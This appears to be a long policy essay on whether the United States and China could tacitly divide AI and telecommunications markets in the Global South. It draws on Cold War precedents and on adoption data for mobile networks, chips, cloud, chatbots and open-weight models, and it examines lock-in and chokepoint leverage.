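An explicit agreement preceded the unspoken rules. In Moscow in October 1944, Winston Churchill wrote percentages of influence on a sheet of paper and passed it to Stalin, who ticked it. Britain would have 90 per cent in Greece. The Soviet Union would have 90 per cent in Romania and 75 per cent in Bulgaria, and the two sides would have equal influence in Hungary and Yugoslavia. Their foreign ministers then bargained over the figures and raised the Soviet share to 80 per cent in both Bulgaria and Hungary.

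Stalin kept his word on Greece. Radchenko writes that Stalin could easily have supported the Greek Communists in their civil war but refused, to keep his side of the bargain. The Soviet Union also dominated Romania, as agreed. Of the countries covered by the bargain, these two came closest to being assigned entirely to one side.

The intermediate percentages worked badly. Although the terms were written down, nobody could say what a power with half the influence in a country was allowed to do there or had to leave to the other. By 1949 Hungary was a one-party Communist state, and Britain had practically no influence there. Yugoslavia's leader, Tito, broke with Stalin in 1948 and left the Soviet bloc.

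Market share is easier to measure than influence. But if the United States and China agreed that American companies should have 60 per cent of Indonesia's cloud market, and their share fell to 55, the United States could not tell whether China had cheated or Chinese companies had just had a good year. A rule that the core networks of American allies contain no Chinese equipment would be more workable, whether or not the governments wrote it down.

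A written agreement does not guarantee restraint either. Germany and the Soviet Union divided Eastern Europe in a secret protocol in 1939, and Germany invaded the Soviet Union less than two years later. Written terms can also embarrass the leaders who agree to them. Churchill later recalled that he had suggested burning his sheet of paper in case people thought it cynical to decide the fate of millions of people this way. Leaders who rely on a tacit understanding avoid that embarrassment, but they have no text to consult when they disagree.

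### What the small states paid

The superpowers' restraint towards each other left smaller states to face the dominant power alone. Soviet forces killed roughly 2,500 Hungarians in 1956, and about 200,000 people fled the country. The 1968 invasion of Czechoslovakia led to two more decades of strict Communist rule. In its own sphere, the United States helped overthrow Guatemala's government in 1954 and sent troops to the Dominican Republic in 1965.

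According to Hast, Keal considered spheres of influence inherently unjust. Edy Kaufman, whom she also discusses, compared a controlled region to a prison but saw differences between the Soviet and American spheres. The Soviet Union controlled its allies' politics more tightly, while the United States dominated Latin America mainly through economic, social and educational ties, and many countries there had a free press and competing parties. O'Rourke and Shifrinson add that liberal institutions developed within the American bloc in Europe, so a sphere need not harm the weaker states in it. The Western Europeans, however, had largely wanted American protection. Stanley Hoffmann concluded in 1987 that the superpowers' rules had preserved order but were ethically flawed and unstable.

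For technology, the closest precedent is probably the Marshall Plan, under which the United States gave Western Europe economic aid from 1948. Poland, Czechoslovakia and Finland wanted to take part but declined under Soviet pressure. The Soviet Union did not have to use force, and the three countries lost money and trade that their western neighbours received. A government that wanted an American cloud provider could lose out similarly if Washington had quietly decided to leave its country to China. The loss would be smaller if the sphere were open and the provider could still bid without official help.

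### Intelsat and Intersputnik

The Cold War also divided satellite communications. In 1964 the United States and its partners founded Intelsat, a consortium that ran satellites for international telephone calls and television. Members' votes were proportional to their shares in the system, which at first gave the American company Comsat a majority. The Soviet Union proposed an alternative, Intersputnik, and in November 1971 signed the agreement establishing it with eight other Communist countries: Bulgaria, Cuba, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Hungary, Mongolia, Poland and Romania.

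Intersputnik's founding agreement described it as an "open international organization" with its seat in Moscow. Any government could join, but hardly any outside the Communist world did at first. A CIA assessment from the early 1970s listed nine members, compared with Intelsat's 83. Intelsat had seven working satellites and more than 50 earth stations, the large ground antennas that link satellites to national telephone networks. Intersputnik was still testing a prototype satellite, and most of its members had not begun building their stations.

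*Cooperation and Competition*, an account of Soviet satellite communications, reports that by the mid-1980s Intelsat had 108 members and served nearly 170 countries, many of which used it without joining. Intelsat had won most of the non-aligned world because it had more capacity and offered a better service. No tacit bargain had reserved those countries for either side.

The two blocs built separate commercial satellite systems but still cooperated on narrow tasks that both valued. In September 1971, weeks before the Intersputnik agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to run their emergency hotline over two satellite circuits, one through Intelsat and one through Soviet satellites. Each government needed a ground station that worked with the other's system. Soviet, American, French and Canadian agencies later built COSPAS-SARSAT, a joint satellite system for finding ships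 and aircraft in distress, which had helped save 200 lives by July 1984.

The division ended because the political blocs dissolved. Intersputnik survived and became a commercial operator, and in 1997 it formed a satellite venture with Lockheed Martin, an American arms manufacturer. By 2009 it had 25 member countries and sold capacity to public and private customers (Intersputnik 2009). Intelsat became a private company in 2001, and Intersputnik now sends observers to the assemblies of the intergovernmental body that remained. But political divisions have begun to reappear, this time among Intersputnik's members. Poland announced in March 2025 that it would leave that August, Czechia has announced plans to leave, and Ukraine is in the process of leaving.

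The history of Intersputnik suggests that two AI ecosystems could reconnect after splitting, but also that a division between them might not be stable. The Soviet Union could keep its allies in Intersputnik, the smaller satellite system, only while it controlled their politics. China has no comparable control over most members of WAICO, so Kazakhstan and Indonesia would probably use whichever AI service suited them better, as most non-aligned countries did with satellites.

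### Four conditions for a tacit line

These cases suggest four conditions under which a tacit sphere can last. Two of them, a clear boundary and the ability to exclude rivals, were already on Latham's list:

- **Both sides can see the line.** The positions of the armies in 1945 were obvious, whereas half the influence in Hungary was not.
- **Each side can observe a breach.** Aircraft could photograph missiles in Cuba.
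- **Each power can keep its rival out.** Soviet troops could do this in Hungary, but Soviet aid could not do it in Indonesia.
- **The stakes match the line.** Each power cares more about its own side than its rival does, and both fear a clash more than they want what lies beyond.

Mobile networks come closest to meeting the conditions for an unspoken division, since their boundaries and builders are easy to see. Keeping the other power out is harder. Weber wrote in 2020 that a power in a technological sphere has "privileged but not exclusive" ability to control the technology there. American intelligence may have a head start in breaking into a Cisco router, for example, but China and Iran can break into it too. He also found that the powers barely recognized each other's spheres. Beijing and Washington had both threatened Germany over whether it would let Huawei into its 5G network.

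Installed equipment might still provide a focal point, much as the positions of the armies did in 1945. In another of Schelling's puzzles, one player received a sheet marked with an X and the other a blank sheet. They won money only if exactly one sheet had an X at the end, and the player with the X got the larger prize. Most players left the sheets as they were. Washington and Beijing could likewise accept the networks as they stand. Washington would stop pressing countries to remove Huawei equipment they already had, and Huawei would stop seeking contracts in allied countries that had banned it. Each side could see whether the other was complying. However, the stakes would resemble those in the puzzle only in countries that one power cared about much more than the other did.

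The visible rule for chips would be "no advanced processors", but officials have to define "advanced", which American export controls do with technical thresholds. After the United States restricted sales to China in October 2022, Nvidia designed slower versions of its processors that stayed within the limits, and a year later the Commerce Department restricted those as well. Dividing third countries by chip performance would encourage the same manoeuvres. Suppliers of nuclear technology specify such details in written lists of controlled goods, which a tacit understanding cannot include.

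Governments can observe large chip shipments more easily than smuggling or the remote rental of processors. The ability to exclude is also unequal, because Washington can withhold the best processors from a country, while Beijing has too few of its own to replace them in large numbers. The two powers' interests also overlap, since both badly want the output of the same Taiwanese factories.

The boundary of a cloud sphere would be harder to see than the data centres inside it. A satellite could photograph a new data centre in Malaysia but could not show whether its customers were in Kuala Lumpur, Jakarta or Shanghai. Neither power could easily keep its rival out, because customers can switch providers. Many governments have also yet to choose a main AI cloud, so neither power has an established position there for the other to respect. Both regard these countries as future customers, and a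 failed attempt to win one costs little more than the bid.

Downloadable models fail all four tests, since neither government could see most downloads or recall the copies. A ministry can ban its staff from using DeepSeek and can inspect their computers, but that is a rule the buyer makes for itself. Both powers would also have little reason to hold back, since supplying one more country costs a developer nothing.

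## What countries in the Global South actually adopt

Any division of the world's AI markets would have to start from what countries already use. Each layer of the technology stack has its own measure of adoption, and some of these measures conflict. Huawei built many of the developing world's mobile networks, while Nvidia supplies most of its advanced AI processors. Most chatbot users choose an American one, but developers increasingly build their products on Chinese models.

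### Mobile networks

Huawei supplied about 70 per cent of Africa's 4G networks, according to a widely quoted estimate. In 2024 it had roughly 30 per cent of telecoms equipment sales worldwide, and ZTE, the other large Chinese supplier, had about 10 per cent. These shares overstate the two companies' position abroad because they include China, where Ericsson and Nokia sell very little. Comparable public figures for Latin America, the Middle East and Southeast Asia are scarce because market-research firms keep most of their regional data for paying clients.

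The African estimate also treats each network as a single purchase, but an operator can buy its base stations from Huawei and its core, the central computers that route traffic and hold subscribers' records, from Ericsson. Counting that network as Huawei's leaves out the European company that supplied the more sensitive part.

Washington's campaign against Huawei began in 2018. Mike Pompeo, then secretary of state, warned governments that they risked losing intelligence sharing and military ties with the United States. Australia and Japan shut Huawei out of 5G early. Britain ordered its operators in 2020 to remove the company's 5G equipment by the end of 2027, Sweden excluded it the same year, and Canada followed in May 2022.

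Far fewer countries in the Global South have excluded Chinese 5G suppliers. India left Huawei and ZTE out of its 5G trials in 2021, a year after Indian and Chinese soldiers fought on their disputed border. Costa Rica excluded Chinese suppliers in 2023. Indonesia signed major deals with Huawei, and even in Turkey, a NATO member, the operator Türk Telekom signed a memorandum with the company in March 2022.

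Some countries kept Chinese suppliers out without a formal ban, so they had nothing to repeal when they later let them in. Malaysia built its first 5G network with Ericsson, but the operator building the second chose Huawei and ZTE. Vietnam had quietly avoided both companies for years, then bought 5G equipment from each in 2025.

Political scientists have tested three explanations for these choices, using 70 of the world's larger economies. They read news reports to place each state, as of 15 October 2021, on a four-point scale from full acceptance of Huawei in 5G to full rejection. They then compared the scores with measures of each explanation:

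- **Threat.** A state that fears China might reject Huawei, or might accept it to appease Beijing. The measures were the state's economic size, its military spending and its distance from Beijing.
- **Protection.** A state that relies on the United States for its security might follow American wishes. The measures were alliances, American troops on its soil and purchases of American arms.
- **Trade.** A state might side with the power it trades with most.

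Protection best explained states' choices about Huawei. The table shows the estimated chance that an otherwise average state would accept the company without restrictions or ban it completely.

| The state's tie to the United States | Full acceptance | Full ban |
|---|---|---|
| No alliance | 41% | 2% |
| Alliance | 20% | 6% |
| Fewest American troops | 44% | 2% |
| Most American troops | 5% | 25% |
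| No American arms | 31% | 4% |
| Largest share of arms from the United States | 8% | 18% |

States that imported more from China were slightly more likely to accept Huawei. States with larger economies and military budgets were more likely to reject it, perhaps because they could better withstand Chinese retaliation. Trade with the United States and distance from Beijing made no difference.

The sample leaves out the smaller economies, which include most of Africa, and none of the measures captures price. The countries that host the most American troops, such as Japan and Germany, are also rich enough to pay more for Ericsson. With only 70 states, the analysis could include just four or five factors at a time, so it could not fully separate the effects of American protection and wealth.

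Still, the finding is consistent with the Council on Foreign Relations' judgement that American threats meant little to countries that were not close security partners. By the same reasoning, the State Department's demand that partners choose between AI coalitions should have more influence in the Philippines, a treaty ally, than in Indonesia.

### Chips and data centres

American companies dominate the supply of advanced AI processors, and China's main limitation is how many it can make. Jeffrey Kessler, the US under secretary of commerce in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could produce at most 200,000 advanced AI chips that year and would deliver most or all of them within China. In November 2025 his department authorised the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest processors. Together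 they could receive the equivalent of up to 70,000, far more than Huawei was likely to export.

Kessler was defending American policy when he gave that estimate, and Huawei has had more than a year to expand production since. Huawei does not publish how many Ascend chips it exports, and official sales records would miss any processors that traders smuggle or resell. Even so, Huawei does not yet have a sphere of influence in AI chips in any large region, because it has had too few chips to sell.

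Africa has few advanced processors from any country. Cassava Technologies, a pan-African company, has been installing Nvidia processors in South Africa and plans to add more in Egypt, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria. Huawei is stronger in ordinary data centres, which store government records and run websites and do not need the best chips. It helped Senegal build a national data centre, financed by a Chinese loan. Chinese influence in Senegal could therefore look strong when measured by data centres but almost absent when measured by AI processors.

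Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Alibaba all run data centres in Southeast Asia. Data centres are especially hard to classify as American or Chinese in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, where Chinese companies such as ByteDance have rented computing power that runs on Nvidia processors. A building there may have a Malaysian owner, American chips and a Chinese tenant whose users live in several other countries.

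Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold 59 per cent of the world's very large data-centre capacity, but much of it is in the United States and serves Americans, so this share does not establish what countries in the Global South adopt either. In Africa, the three companies have concentrated their full-scale data centres in South Africa. Alibaba sells its Qwen models to businesses in Southeast Asia and Africa through its own cloud (Rai, 2026, *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*). It can therefore compete for customers there without matching the American companies' total capacity.

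### Which chatbots people use

*U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets* (Wang and Siler-Evans, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, compares seven American and thirteen Chinese chatbot services in 135 countries, using estimates of website visits. In August 2025, the last month covered, the American services received about 93 per cent of nearly 8.2 billion visits.

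Chinese services' share of visits rose from 3 per cent to 13 per cent in the two months after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, then fell to about 6 per cent by August. Visits to American services kept growing throughout. The totals include visits from China itself, so Chinese services had a smaller share of visits from the rest of the world.

Over the first eight months of 2025, Chinese services received more than 10 per cent of visits in 30 countries and more than 20 per cent in 11. In Yemen their share rose from 5 per cent in 2024 to 35 per cent, while in the United States it rose from 0.4 to 4.4 per cent. The 2025 figures are averages that include DeepSeek's best months, so the shares in many countries had probably fallen by August.

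Chinese services gained most in poorer countries and in those with close ties to China. But income per person explains only about 6 per cent of the variation between countries in the use of Chinese chatbots (a correlation of −0.25).

Wang and Siler-Evans considered three other explanations and found none of them convincing:

- **Price.** Chinese developers charged programmers between a sixth and a quarter of American prices, but ordinary users rarely saw the difference because the main chatbots all had free versions. Only about 2 per cent of ChatGPT's users paid.
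- **Language.** Chinese models had largely caught up. Alibaba's Qwen went from 26 languages to 119 in one generation, although developers' lists of supported languages say little about how well a model writes in each.
- **Diplomacy.** Chinese embassies had announced 401 AI cooperation activities by May 2025, compared with 304 by American embassies. Wang and Siler-Evans doubted that embassy announcements influenced what people typed into their browsers.

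They suspected that quality mattered most, since people everywhere tried DeepSeek once it was nearly as good as its American rivals. If so, the market could change quickly again. Their traffic data are now more than a year old, and both countries have since released several generations of better models.

Website visits also exclude phone apps, programs that call a model directly and models that run on a customer's own machines. Leaving out the last group mainly undercounts use of Chinese models, since the leading American models are mostly closed. The lack of app data matters in Africa, where many people have a phone but no computer. DeepSeek's popularity in many places tracked its position as a default chatbot on phones from Chinese makers such as Huawei, according to ClickOrlando's *DeepSeek's AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says* (2026). RAND's figures would not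 count someone who opened the app on such a phone.

Microsoft estimates AI use from anonymous data about activity on its own products, adjusted for each country's mix of devices, internet access and population. Its *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimated DeepSeek's market share in the second half of 2025 at 89 per cent in China, 56 per cent in Belarus, 49 per cent in Cuba and 43 per cent in Russia. It put DeepSeek use in Africa at two to four times the level in other regions.

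Estimates of DeepSeek's share in African countries are uncertain. The Financial Times' *Microsoft warns that China is winning AI race outside the west* (2026) put it at 18 per cent in Ethiopia and 17 per cent in Zimbabwe, while the Associated Press reported African shares of 11 to 14 per cent from the same research. Microsoft also has to adjust its estimates most where few people use its software, and it competes with DeepSeek for customers.

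Even so, the two studies broadly agree that DeepSeek had a noticeable minority of users in Africa and was strongest where American companies face restrictions or do not offer their services. Belarus, Cuba and Russia look more like a Chinese sphere than any African country does, but American sanctions and company policies helped to create that sphere, so it reflects American withdrawal from the market more than American tolerance of a Chinese success.

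DeepSeek can have a large share of a country's AI users and still reach few people. If 10 per cent of adults in one country use AI and half of them choose DeepSeek, it reaches 5 per cent of adults. If 60 per cent of adults in another country use AI and a tenth of them choose DeepSeek, it reaches 6 per cent.

Most people in the Global South do not yet use AI products. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) put use at 15.4 per cent of working-age people there and 27.5 per cent in the Global North. The figures rose to 16.2 and 28.8 per cent in the second quarter, according to IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese news report on the following edition. Poor electricity supply, internet access and digital skills hold back many non-users, and neither the US nor the Chinese government can remove these barriers by offering better chatbots.

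### Downloads, volume and money

Chinese developers are far ahead in open-weight models. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 language models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. Chinese models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025 and had 1.15 billion cumulative downloads by March 2026, compared with 723 million for American models and 163 million for European ones. In February 2026, about 70 per cent of new derivatives, which other developers adapt from existing models, were based on Chinese models.

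These counts classify a model by the country where its developer is headquartered and do not show where its downloaders live, so they are evidence of worldwide popularity and only indirect evidence of what Nigerians or Indonesians use.

The number of downloads also differs from the number of users, because Hugging Face records a download whenever a person or program requests a model's files. A programmer whose automatic tests fetch a small model 20 times a day generates 600 downloads a month, while a ministry that downloads a large model once and runs it for 50,000 civil servants generates one. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, which can often run on a single ordinary graphics card, accounted for about three quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked.

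Alibaba's many small Qwen models benefit from this. Lambert and Brand compared models only with others of similar size, using a download target for each size class. Two large American models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, had roughly 17 to 20 times the target for their class. DeepSeek V3.2 fell well short of its target.

Download totals also vary by source. According to Rai, Alibaba announced in August 2026 that Qwen had been downloaded more than 3 billion times in six months, or about 500 million times a month. Lambert and Brand had recorded about 154 million downloads in February. Growth may explain some of the difference, and the two counts may cover different models and websites. Hugging Face (2026) attributed 41 per cent of downloads over the previous year to Chinese models, and noted that about half of all downloads on its site were of models from individuals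 or groups with no clear home country.

OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many companies' models, provides a better measure of work done because it counts tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that the service handled 210 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November 2026, and that six Chinese models processed 111 trillion of them. One version of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash alone processed about 65 trillion.

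The three American models in the same ranking processed 19 trillion tokens, but this sixfold gap does not measure the total business of Chinese and American developers. The ranking covered only the nine most popular models, and other models processed the remaining 80 trillion tokens. OpenRouter's data also excludes purchases that many large companies make directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, or through their usual cloud provider.

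Spending on the platform follows a different pattern. Writing software is the largest category, at 16.2 per cent. In *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus*, written for a Chinese state website, 陈 (2026) reported that Claude Opus 5.5 received 22 per cent of the spending in that category and the leading Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, received 10.1 per cent.

One side can lead in volume and the other in revenue because their prices differ. Suppose Chinese models process 60 per cent of all tokens at $1 per million, and American models process the other 40 per cent at $5 per million. For every 100 million tokens, the Chinese developers earn $60 and the American developers earn $200, or 77 per cent of the revenue.

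In the argument about market share, revenue is the most useful measure for judging whether sales abroad pay for the next model. Volume and derivatives are better indicators of whose tools programmers know, and visits of which company ordinary people turn to. A strategist who relied only on downloads would conclude that America had already lost, while RAND's visits alone could easily suggest that China had hardly started.

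### Why African developers choose Chinese models

Many African developers prefer open-weight models because of affordability, access and agency, according to Jane Munga of the Carnegie Endowment. In *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa*, Munga (2026) argues that their choice of what China offers should not be seen as choosing China.

The simplest reason is cost. A company that uses a closed model pays its developer for every request, so its bill grows as it gains customers. With an open-weight model, it pays for computers and electricity but owes the developer nothing per request. A start-up whose customers can pay only a few cents a month may not survive without this saving.

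Users of a closed model can also lose access to it, as the June 2026 order against Anthropic showed. Control over the model, which Munga calls agency, matters most for adapting it to local languages. A team that has the weights can train the model further on local text, while the owner of a closed model decides how much customers may change.

AfriqueQwen is one such adaptation. Researchers, including a group at McGill University in Canada, continued training Alibaba's Qwen 3 on text in 20 African languages. They did not need Alibaba's permission or its help finding the text. The project also adapted Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, so its methods were not specific to a Chinese model.

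Uganda's Sunflower, a model for several local languages, shows how easily a developer's preference for a base model can change. Sunbird AI built Sunflower on Qwen 3 but used Gemma for newer work. The smaller Gemma models cost about the same to train, needed less computing power to run and could fit on a phone. Sunbird could also train them on speech as well as text, which helps people who cannot read well.

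One developer's decision is weak evidence about a whole continent, but it shows that an American company can win back a customer with a suitable open model, without diplomatic threats or a subsidised data centre. Luong (2026) argues in *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission, that open release and low prices bring users to Chinese models, and that those users' improvements then attract more users. Qwen's lead in derivative models fits her account, although Sunbird's choice suggests that users can still switch.

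### American companies use them too

Developers in rich countries respond to the same advantages. The Republican chairs of two US House committees reported on 20 November 2026 that American start-ups and large companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they were cheap, easy to customise and good. Their examples included Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The chairs called this a security risk and recommended barring such models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

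American use of Chinese models is hard to measure in full because companies may not want to advertise it. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) found in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* that researchers at American companies regularly mention Chinese models in their scientific papers, with only a modest preference for American ones. References to Qwen and DeepSeek are almost absent from American patents.

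Jin and colleagues suspect that lawyers and political caution keep the names of Chinese models out of patents. Delay may also explain some of the gap, since the patent office normally publishes an application 18 months after filing, and Chinese models became popular only in 2025. Their evidence from scientific papers makes it difficult to draw a Chinese sphere in models on a map, because the sphere would include part of San Francisco.

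### Regions or layers

The table lists suppliers by layer for three regions. Most suppliers in each column would come from one country if the world were splitting into regional spheres, whereas a split by layer would produce that pattern in each row.

| Layer | Southeast Asia | The Gulf | Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile networks | Chinese and European | Chinese and European | Mostly Chinese |
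| Advanced AI chips | American | American | American, in small numbers |
| Cloud and data centres | American, Chinese and local | American and local | American in South Africa; Chinese in some government centres |
| Chatbots | Mostly American | Mostly American | Mostly American, with more use of DeepSeek |
| Models that developers adapt | Chinese and American | Chinese and American | Chinese and American |

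The rows are more uniform than the columns, so the pattern is closer to a split by layer than to regional spheres. But neither the United States nor China is the only supplier of networks, cloud services or open-weight models. Many countries combine technology from both, and Kazakhstan, with its Chinese-built language model and American-backed data centres, is an unusually visible example.

Chips are the only technology where one government clearly has the power to keep its rival's customers waiting, and Washington uses that power through export licences. Huawei leads in African networks with a large market share, but competitors can still challenge it at the next tender. Russia, Belarus and Cuba are the strongest candidates for a regional Chinese sphere in chatbots, but American strategists propose to concede other markets.

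Dividing influence by region would therefore require changes on both sides that few customers have asked for. To leave Africa to China, Washington would have to stop Nvidia's sales there, and Africans would have to switch from ChatGPT to DeepSeek. Tacitly accepting Huawei's existing mobile networks would change much less, since most of the governments concerned have already accepted them.

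## Whether adopting a stack binds a country to its supplier

The United States would lose little by accepting Huawei's networks in Kenya if Kenya could replace them cheaply when Kenyan interests changed. It would lose much more if the first contract also determined who built the next two networks. This is called lock-in, when the cost of switching keeps a buyer with its supplier after the first purchase. Most businesses have some lock-in, and it rarely threatens a country's independence. It gives a foreign government power only if that government can use the supplier to watch the buyer or cut it off.

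### How a buyer becomes dependent

Some switching costs arise because a company's equipment works best with other equipment it makes. A mobile operator usually adds 5G radios to masts that already carry its 4G equipment, and the two have to work closely together. After Britain banned Huawei from 5G, Vodafone had to replace the old equipment at its Huawei sites before it could add 5G there. Its network chief, Andrea Donà, said it had scaled back 5G as a result, according to City AM's *BT boss says Huawei ban cost firm £500m*.

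Staff experience also makes it harder to change suppliers. Technicians who have run Huawei's software for ten years know its faults, and during a change they would have to learn the new supplier's system while keeping the old one running.

A loan can outlast the equipment it paid for. Suppose a Chinese state bank lends a ministry the money for a network, to be repaid over fifteen years, on condition that a Chinese company builds it. If the ministry replaces the network after five years, it still owes ten years of payments and must also pay for the second network.

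The need for parts and repairs gives China leverage over Sorania's network, but it can also give other countries leverage over China. Rhodium Group describes an American bill, the MATCH Act, that would press the Netherlands and Japan to stop their companies from servicing certain machines in Chinese chip factories. Without service, the machines could degrade and eventually fail.

AI chips tie a country to its supplier mostly through software such as Nvidia's CUDA. The processors go out of date within several years, but the programs written for them remain and make it easier to buy the same brand again.

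Buying one layer of the stack can also lead a country to buy the next. *AI cooperation under the shadow of China's Digital Silk Road*, a February 2026 report from the Atlantic Council's DFRLab, explains that Chinese companies increasingly sell networks, data centres, applications and rules for governing them as a bundle. State banks and overseas Chinese chambers of commerce help to arrange the deals. A government that has bought one part has a reason to buy the neighbouring parts from the same seller, because they will work together and one company will maintain them. Each addition makes switching suppliers harder, as Cronin and Lai also warn.

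Beijing may not have planned each step, since DFRLab describes the Digital Silk Road, the digital part of the Belt and Road programme, as a loose framework in which companies sometimes attach the official label to projects they were already pursuing. DFRLab also reports that customers are increasingly aware of the risks of long-term dependence, and worry about debt and surveillance.

The pressure to take the next layer from the same supplier is much weaker at the model layer. Rhodium Group judges lock-in there "hard to achieve", because changing models is far easier than replacing hardware and many companies already run several at once. The American cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, for example, nearly halved its spending on AI, partly by sending its engineers' routine requests to cheap Chinese models and keeping expensive ones for harder work. A company that uses several models this way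 can drop one without rebuilding anything else.

Rhodium expects Beijing to try to turn the popularity of Chinese models into sales of Chinese applications, devices and eventually data centres with Chinese chips. So far there is little sign of this. Huawei's reported efforts to export small numbers of Ascend chips to the Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Malaysia failed under the threat of an American backlash. Huawei's flagship Ascend system also needs about two and a half times as much electricity as a comparable Nvidia one for the same computing power, a disadvantage in countries where electricity is scarce. The African developers who build on Qwen do not need Chinese hardware to run it.

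### Watching and cutting off

*Weaponized interdependence* (Farrell and Newman 2019) explains how a government can turn a commercial network into a source of power. Global networks tend to run through a few hubs. A government that has legal jurisdiction over a hub, and domestic institutions capable of using it, can watch what passes through (the panopticon effect) or deny others access (the chokepoint effect). *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner 2020) describes the result as a bargaining advantage that an actor gains from its position in a network.

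One of Farrell and Newman's two case studies is SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries payment messages between the world's banks. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury used subpoenas to obtain records of international transfers from SWIFT, which kept a copy of its data in Virginia. The public learned of the programme in 2006. SWIFT later reorganised its data centres so that messages within Europe stayed in Europe. The location of the servers therefore matters to a government choosing a cloud, as well as the nationality of the company.

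The best-known allegation against China concerns the African Union's headquarters in Addis Ababa. China paid for the building, a Chinese state company built it, and Huawei supplied much of the computer equipment. In January 2018 the French newspaper Le Monde reported that the building's computers had sent data to servers in Shanghai every night for five years. According to its unnamed sources, technicians noticed in January 2017 that the network was busiest between midnight and two in the morning, when the offices were almost empty. The sources said hidden microphones were also found.

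China's ambassador to the African Union called the report absurd. Moussa Faki Mahamat, the chair of the African Union Commission, said the allegations were totally false, and Huawei denied that its equipment had leaked any data. Nobody has published the technical evidence, so outsiders cannot tell whether the allegations are true. The African Union's conduct is also inconclusive. Le Monde reported that the organisation replaced its servers and declined a Chinese offer to configure the new ones, but in 2019 the organisation signed a further cooperation agreement with Huawei.

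It is easier to show that China can spy through its companies than that it has done so. Its 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organisations to support state intelligence work, so Huawei would find it hard to refuse a request.

The clearest American case of cutting off access to AI is the US government's order to Anthropic on 12 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from the models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply immediately, Anthropic switched off both models for all customers, including Americans. The government's letter cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, but it thought the flaw too minor to justify a recall.

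Washington lifted the controls after 18 days, as Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported. Anthropic's older models had stayed available throughout, so most customers lost only their best tool. But a ministry that had built a service on Fable 5 learned that a letter from Washington could stop it the same evening, even though the order was not an attempt to coerce any foreign country. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, adds that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its newest model to vetted partners.

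China has used its hold over minerals in a similar way. In 2023 it restricted exports of gallium and germanium in response to American chip controls. Data centres need large amounts of optical fibre, which contains germanium, and China produces about 79 per cent of the world's supply, according to Rhodium Group. The rare-earth rules that Beijing announced in October 2025 went further. They would have required a Chinese licence for trade between two other countries in foreign-made magnets and related products if Chinese dysprosium or terbium made up as little as 0.1 per cent of the contents. Beijing postponed this rule for a year under a truce with Washington.

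These controls threaten any country whose factories need the minerals, whether it bought its phone network from Huawei or from Ericsson, so China has this leverage whether Washington wins or concedes a telecoms market. The danger that Beijing could order a Chinese company to switch off a foreign country's mobile network or cloud is real, but there is no well-documented case of it doing so.

A government that uses a chokepoint also gives its customers a reason to leave. Rhodium reports that the shutdown of Fable 5 strengthened demand among companies and middle powers for models that no one could revoke. Beijing would face the same reaction if it shut down a network in Kenya, because ministries in Indonesia and Brazil would see it happen.

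### The price of leaving a network

Britain and the United States have both tried to remove Huawei equipment from working networks, so the costs are unusually well known.

Britain at first planned to keep Huawei out of the core of its 5G networks and limit it to 35 per cent of the outer parts. In July 2020 ministers decided to remove the company completely. According to the UK government's *Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027*, they did so because new American sanctions had cut Huawei off from products based on American chip technology, and British experts could no longer guarantee the security of equipment made with substitutes. Through these sanctions, the United States made a Chinese product less attractive in a third country without offering a replacement.

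The minister responsible, Oliver Dowden, told Parliament that the decision would cost up to £2 billion and delay 5G by two to three years (Civil Service World, *UK 5G network faces three-year delay and £2bn extra cost*). The operator BT put its own cost at £500 million. The work has also gone more slowly than the industry expected. *Huawei swap-out blamed as London 5G lags UK rivals* (Tarre, 2026) reported an analyst's view that the swap-out was one reason London's 5G had fallen behind that of other British cities.

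The American programme pays carriers, mostly small ones with no more than two million customers each, to remove Huawei and ZTE equipment. Regulators approved cost estimates of $4.98 billion, but Congress at first provided only $1.9 billion. By June 2026, more than six years after Congress passed the law, carriers had certified that removal was complete for 53 of the 126 main applications, according to the FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026). Most of the others had missed the May deadline and received extensions. Carriers have blamed delays on the shortage of money, late deliveries, a lack of workers and the weather.

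The same work would be a heavier burden for a poorer country. Dowden's £2 billion is about £30 per person in Britain. At that rate Sorania, with its thirty million people, would pay about £900 million, or roughly $1.2 billion. If its economy produces $60 billion a year, that is 2 per cent of annual output, compared with about 0.1 per cent for Britain. Sorania's actual cost could be lower, because British labour is expensive, or higher, because Sorania bought its whole network from Huawei.

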